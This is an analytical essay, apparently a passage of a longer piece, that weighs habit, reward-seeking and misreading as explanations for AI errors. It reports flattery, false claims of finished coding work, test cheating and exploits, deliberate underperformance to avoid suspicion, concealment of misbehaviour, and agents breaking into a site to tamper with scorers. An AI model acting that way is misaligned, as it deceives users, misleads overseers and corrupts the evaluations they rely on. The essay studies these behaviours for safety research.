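Chatbots flatter their users, and coding assistants sometimes claim to have finished work that they haven't. In the narrow-training experiments, researchers knew what had caused the bad behaviour because they had chosen the bad examples. With a released model, outsiders see only the error and have to guess which part of a long training process produced it. The error doesn't prove that the model adopted a proxy instead of human values, because a model can make the same error for several reasons, some of which don't involve any concept of a grader.

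### Three explanations of one error

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to convert a program to a new design and test it. The assistant converts half of the program, runs no tests and reports that the job is done.

The false report could be a learned habit. If graders in training gave high marks to confident summaries and couldn't check the work closely, the assistant may now end every job with a confident summary. A reward-seeking assistant would write the same summary because it believes the summary will satisfy whoever scores the job. The assistant could also have misread the request and thought the user wanted only a first version that left the old code working.

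Højmark and colleagues count a monitor that watches a model in everyday use as a "grader". They also count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself. Clear evidence that a model seeks reward would therefore not establish its final goal. In principle, a model that had adopted human values could seek reward to protect those values.

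The three explanations predict different responses to a change in circumstances.

| Explanation | The grader's preference changes | No grader is present | The user states a contrary wish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned habit | The error continues until further training removes it | The error continues | The error continues, even if the model acknowledges the wish |
| Reward-seeking | The error changes once the model learns of the new preference | The error loses its purpose, unless the model suspects a grader | The outcome depends on whether the model thinks its grader rewards obeying the user |
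| Honest misreading | The error changes only if the model treats the preference as a clue to what people want | The error continues | The error stops once the model understands the wish |

The last column describes the easiest test to run, but its results can be ambiguous. If the user says "don't call it finished until the tests pass" and the assistant complies, it may have misread the first request, or it may expect its grader to reward obedience. If it instead makes another false claim, it is unlikely to have misread the request. But a reward-seeking assistant could also make that claim if it had learned that its graders never check.

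Removing the grader is difficult in practice because a model may suspect one where none exists, and Højmark and colleagues note that current models do make this mistake. They also point out that without a grader, nothing ties a reward-seeker's behaviour to what its developers intend, so its behaviour is hard to predict.

An example with invented numbers shows how much more we can learn from the first column. Start with equal odds on the three explanations. The false report alone doesn't change them if all three predict it equally well. Suppose the assistant then repeats the error after the user objects, which has a probability of 80% under habit, 40% under reward-seeking and 5% under misreading. Habit is now 64% likely, reward-seeking 32% and misreading 4%. Next, the assistant comes to believe that its grader penalises false reports, and it stops making them. If the probability of its stopping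 is 10% under habit, 80% under reward-seeking and 70% under misreading, then reward-seeking rises to 74% and habit, the leading explanation until then, falls to 18%.

### Flattery

OpenAI attributed the flattery in its April 2025 GPT-4o update partly to a new reward signal based on users' clicks. This is good evidence that reward contributed to the flattery, but it doesn't show that the model had any concept of being scored. A learned habit is enough to explain the increase in flattery, because reward can strengthen such a habit whatever the model knows about its raters.

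A reward-seeking chatbot should praise a weak business plan only for raters who reward praise. If a chatbot could predict what each audience rewards and still praised the plan to all of them, it would probably be acting out of habit.

An honest misreading of what people want is a more plausible explanation for flattery than for a false report about code. People who share a plan often do want encouragement, and the raters' preference for agreeable answers was often largest where the user was right. A chatbot could conclude that people value support more than criticism. It would then be acting on a flawed concept of what people want, which is closer to Wentworth's hope than to the commenter's prediction. In that case, a clear request for blunt criticism should be enough to end the praise.

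Imitation could also produce flattery without any reward. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay by Ryan Greenblatt, suggests that older models such as GPT-4o often went along with the user's mood, in something like role-play. A model that has learned to continue text in the same tone might answer a grandiose message grandiosely. Imitation alone can't explain why flattery increased after OpenAI changed the rewards, but it could explain why the model flattered some users to begin with, and the rewards could then have amplified that flattery.

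### Work that only looks finished

Coding errors are more informative because users can compare what a model says with what it did. Greenblatt's essay is mostly about his own work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits, and to let users interrupt it at various points. The model added new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It didn't add any of the interruption points, and it ran no tests. The program's existing tests still passed because the code they covered hadn't changed.

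In its summary, the model described all this as keeping the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the conversion, it said it hadn't. He then explicitly told it to remove the old versions, and it again did only part of the job without mentioning that the rest was unfinished.

Models typically made the same admission immediately when he asked whether they had completed their full instructions. In another case, he had AIs write a set of questions meant to take several steps each to answer, but the questions gave away an intermediate step. A model showed him a neatly formatted sample without comment. When he asked if there were any issues, it identified the problem at once.

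These admissions are evidence against the models having honestly misread the request, since they evidently understood what Greenblatt had wanted. They are not conclusive, because a direct question may prompt a check that the model hadn't made before. Greenblatt's attempts to stop the behaviour are better evidence. His software let the model finish only if it wrote a sentence promising that it had completed a checklist, and the model sometimes wrote the sentence when it hadn't. It also cited time constraints that didn't exist.

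Some of the behaviour looks like habit. Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before it ran out of context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. Greenblatt suggests that running out may have been risky in training. Opus 4.6 has a window of a million tokens, yet it tended to stop at around 500,000 to 700,000. Stopping that early had little benefit, as we would expect if the behaviour were left over from training.

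Other details fit reward-seeking better. The models tended to skip difficult parts whose absence wasn't obvious. When an AI reviewer pointed out a gap, they often made excuses, which the reviewer often accepted. They responded much more readily when a human even hinted that something was missing. However, a habit can also depend on cues, so a model could have learned to respond differently to humans and AI reviewers without considering who would score it.

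Greenblatt's own term is "apparent-success-seeking". He thinks much of the behaviour, perhaps most of it, comes from a jumble of drives that did well in training rather than a single goal of appearing successful. He also grants that some failures could be innocent mistakes that a more capable model wouldn't make.

The problems were worst on large tasks whose results are hard to check. The share of cases in which the proxy and people's wishes conflict, d in the earlier formula, is likely to be highest on these tasks, because a grader who can't tell whether the work is complete will often reward a false claim that it is. Habit and reward-seeking both predict errors on such tasks. Misreading might too, because people often describe them vaguely, but it doesn't explain why the mistakes so regularly made the work look better.

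The essay is limited as evidence about models in general because it describes one person's experience, and he often ran models unattended for long periods on tasks near the edge of their abilities. He gave about a 70% chance that the problems would shrink greatly within a year on comparable tasks, but he thought similar failures were very likely to persist on tasks where even experts disagree about the quality of the work.

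### Cheating on tests

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found so much cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it couldn't reliably estimate the model's time horizon. This is a measure of ability: the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

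| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and 270 hours is far beyond what METR's tasks can measure.

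A fixed habit doesn't easily explain some of the cheating. In one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test set. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Sol had to work out how each task would be scored and find a way to use that. A habit such as "look for an answer file" could have prompted the first step, but the later steps depended on what Sol found.

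Models probably misread the task in some of the cases. METR says that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. The Redwood Research essay gives the example of security work, where simulating part of an attack can be a legitimate way to develop the rest. Models sometimes presented mostly simulated results as full successes. Explicit instructions about what counted as cheating often prevented the worst cases, though milder exaggerations continued. The improvement suggests that the models had been unsure of the rules or had taken advantage of their vagueness.

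Concealment is harder to explain as a misreading, because a model that thinks its conduct is acceptable has little reason to hide it. METR observed that Sol concealed misbehaviour, and the incidents that OpenAI shared included attempts to tell another copy of the model to hide evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite a similar case from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos. The model had gained access to the correct answers without permission and submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model acting only from a habit of collecting points would not give some up to avoid suspicion.

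OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6, as quoted by R&D World, reports "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". Fabricated results are more ambiguous evidence than an exploit aimed at a hidden test. A model could produce them out of a habit of supplying whatever a report usually contains, or because it expects a grader to accept them.

The clearest statement of motive comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood found the agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how their test's scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. According to The Decoder, METR has also called for investigations into the "motives" behind such incidents and how training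 produced them.

Checkpoints from the o3 training run provide simpler examples. In one, a user asked for an odd number, but information attached to the request showed that a grader rewarded even ones. In its written reasoning, the model explicitly put satisfying the grader ahead of the user's request. Højmark and colleagues chose this transcript as an illustration, but they also measured how often such behaviour occurred in tests designed to elicit it. The two checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of transcripts and wrote about the grader in 30–32%, so they took some of these actions without writing about the grader. Neither checkpoint had been through safety training, so the rates don't carry over to released models.

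### The dispute over reflexes

If models readily seek reward in tests, it is puzzling that so many people find them useful. In an online exchange in 2026, an essayist who regularly uses GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 argued that a model that began every task by looking for a way to cheat would be almost worthless. Yet Sol discusses software design sensibly with him and writes code without tampering with the tests. He suggested that models behave differently in "graded episodes", tasks that look as if they will be scored.

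The essayist considers the errors that remain in everyday use to be reflexes because they don't adapt to new evidence. Fable 5 can agree that a user dislikes its stock phrases and explain accurately why they are annoying, then use them again anyway. A model trying to please the user would change its approach. He supposes that someone at the company once thought certain phrases would please people and wrote scoring criteria to encourage them. The model that applied the criteria would have checked only for the phrases, so Fable would have learned to produce them whether or not they pleased anyone.

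One of the researchers behind the o3 studies replied that models adapt to what they believe the grader wants, and cited the grader gap as evidence. He thought the essayist relied too much on his own experience, since Greenblatt and others often see cheating in ordinary coding work. He also questioned the essayist's idea that Sol's skill at software design had spread from training on tasks with checkable answers. Companies commonly have one model grade another's work against written criteria, so they may have rewarded good design directly.

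The two agree more than the tone of their exchange suggests. The essayist said he was already convinced that models adapt to graders in some settings, and he had cited the grader-gap study himself. He also found it plausible that many users regularly see cheating. The researcher agreed that the weaker claim, that reward-seeking varies with context and is probably less common in everyday use, was reasonable. They still disagree about how common it is in everyday use and how far personal experience can settle the matter.

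Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. They suggest that a model might rely on simple rules for pleasing users in chat but reason about graders in long coding jobs. In samples of real use, OpenAI confirmed reasoning about oversight or scoring in about 0.01% of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns. These rates include only reasoning that the models wrote down and OpenAI's monitors flagged, so the true rates could be higher.

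A user's complaint tests for reward-seeking only if the model thinks its grader cares about that user, which weakens the argument for reflexes. Suppose Fable wanted the approval of a judge that rewards stock phrases regardless of the user's reaction. It would agree with the complaint and then repeat the phrases, just as a model with reflexes would. The essayist partly anticipates this when he notes that a judge of user satisfaction would see that the user was unhappy, but that rules out only one kind of judge. Changing what the model believes about its grader would be a better test.

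Anthropic's steering experiment also blurs the distinction. When researchers suppressed an early Fable model's representation of a grader, it advertised its own good conduct less often. The essayist takes this to mean that the model cared less about the judge, and points out that it didn't adapt its behaviour to a new situation. But if suppressing the representation weakens the habit, the two are connected. The model may have learned a fixed response to a sense of being graded. Another participant thought the difference was one of degree, since more varied training would make reflexes sensitive to more features of the situation.

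The contrast between graded episodes and everyday use could also come from differences in how long models work unattended. Several participants said models cheat when they are stuck or have worked unattended for a long time. Training tasks and tests often involve long unattended runs, as does Greenblatt's work, whereas the essayist usually gives instructions and corrections along the way. But one of the essayist's informal comparisons suggests that scoring does matter. A model exploited flaws in a numerical score he gave it to raise, but its solutions were closer to what he wanted when he described the same criteria without a score.

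Good behaviour is also hard to interpret. In one test, OpenAI told a late o3 checkpoint not to use code for its calculations. The model's reasoning included the option of using code anyway and the possibility that a monitor might see this, and ended in a decision to obey. A model that doesn't cheat in everyday use could likewise be acting out of concern for the user or to avoid getting caught.

### Predicting an error without pursuing the proxy

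The commenter on Wentworth's post argued that a model has to represent proxies to predict text about how AI systems fail. That is plausible, but a model can predict such failures without failing in the same ways, just as a fraud investigator can predict how people will falsify accounts without wanting to do it.

A model's ability to predict published errors is very weak evidence about its goals, because any capable model should have it. Suppose that 99% of models that pursue a proxy can predict the errors, and that 95% of other models can too. If the probability that a model pursues the proxy starts at 50%, a correct prediction raises it to only 51%.

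These errors and a concept of the rater can also occur separately. A model can flatter out of habit without having a concept of raters, and Opus 5 sometimes used its concept of a grader to turn down extra points.

The commenter's argument needs only the weaker claim that a model can more easily adopt a proxy that it represents. Errors that come from habit are weak evidence about this claim, because reward could produce them in a model that had no concept of a grader. The exploits that METR found and the agents' interest in their scorer are more relevant, since they involved working out how a grader behaves. But these behaviors appeared after extensive reinforcement learning, so they don't show which concept the models adopted first.

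Reports of these errors are now public, and later models may train on them. Experiments with invented documents have shown that training on text about reward hacking can affect what a model learns from a flawed grader. Published accounts also make a model's explanations of its own behaviour less informative. When Greenblatt questioned Opus 4.5 about its imaginary time constraints, it said that it had been looking for an excuse to stop. He thought this answer was worth little more than another AI's interpretation of the transcript. A later model trained on his essay could repeat this explanation whether or not it was true of that model.

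A fall in visible errors would also be ambiguous. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported it, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. For example, a model that no longer claims to have finished incomplete work may have learned either to finish the work or to avoid false claims that people check.
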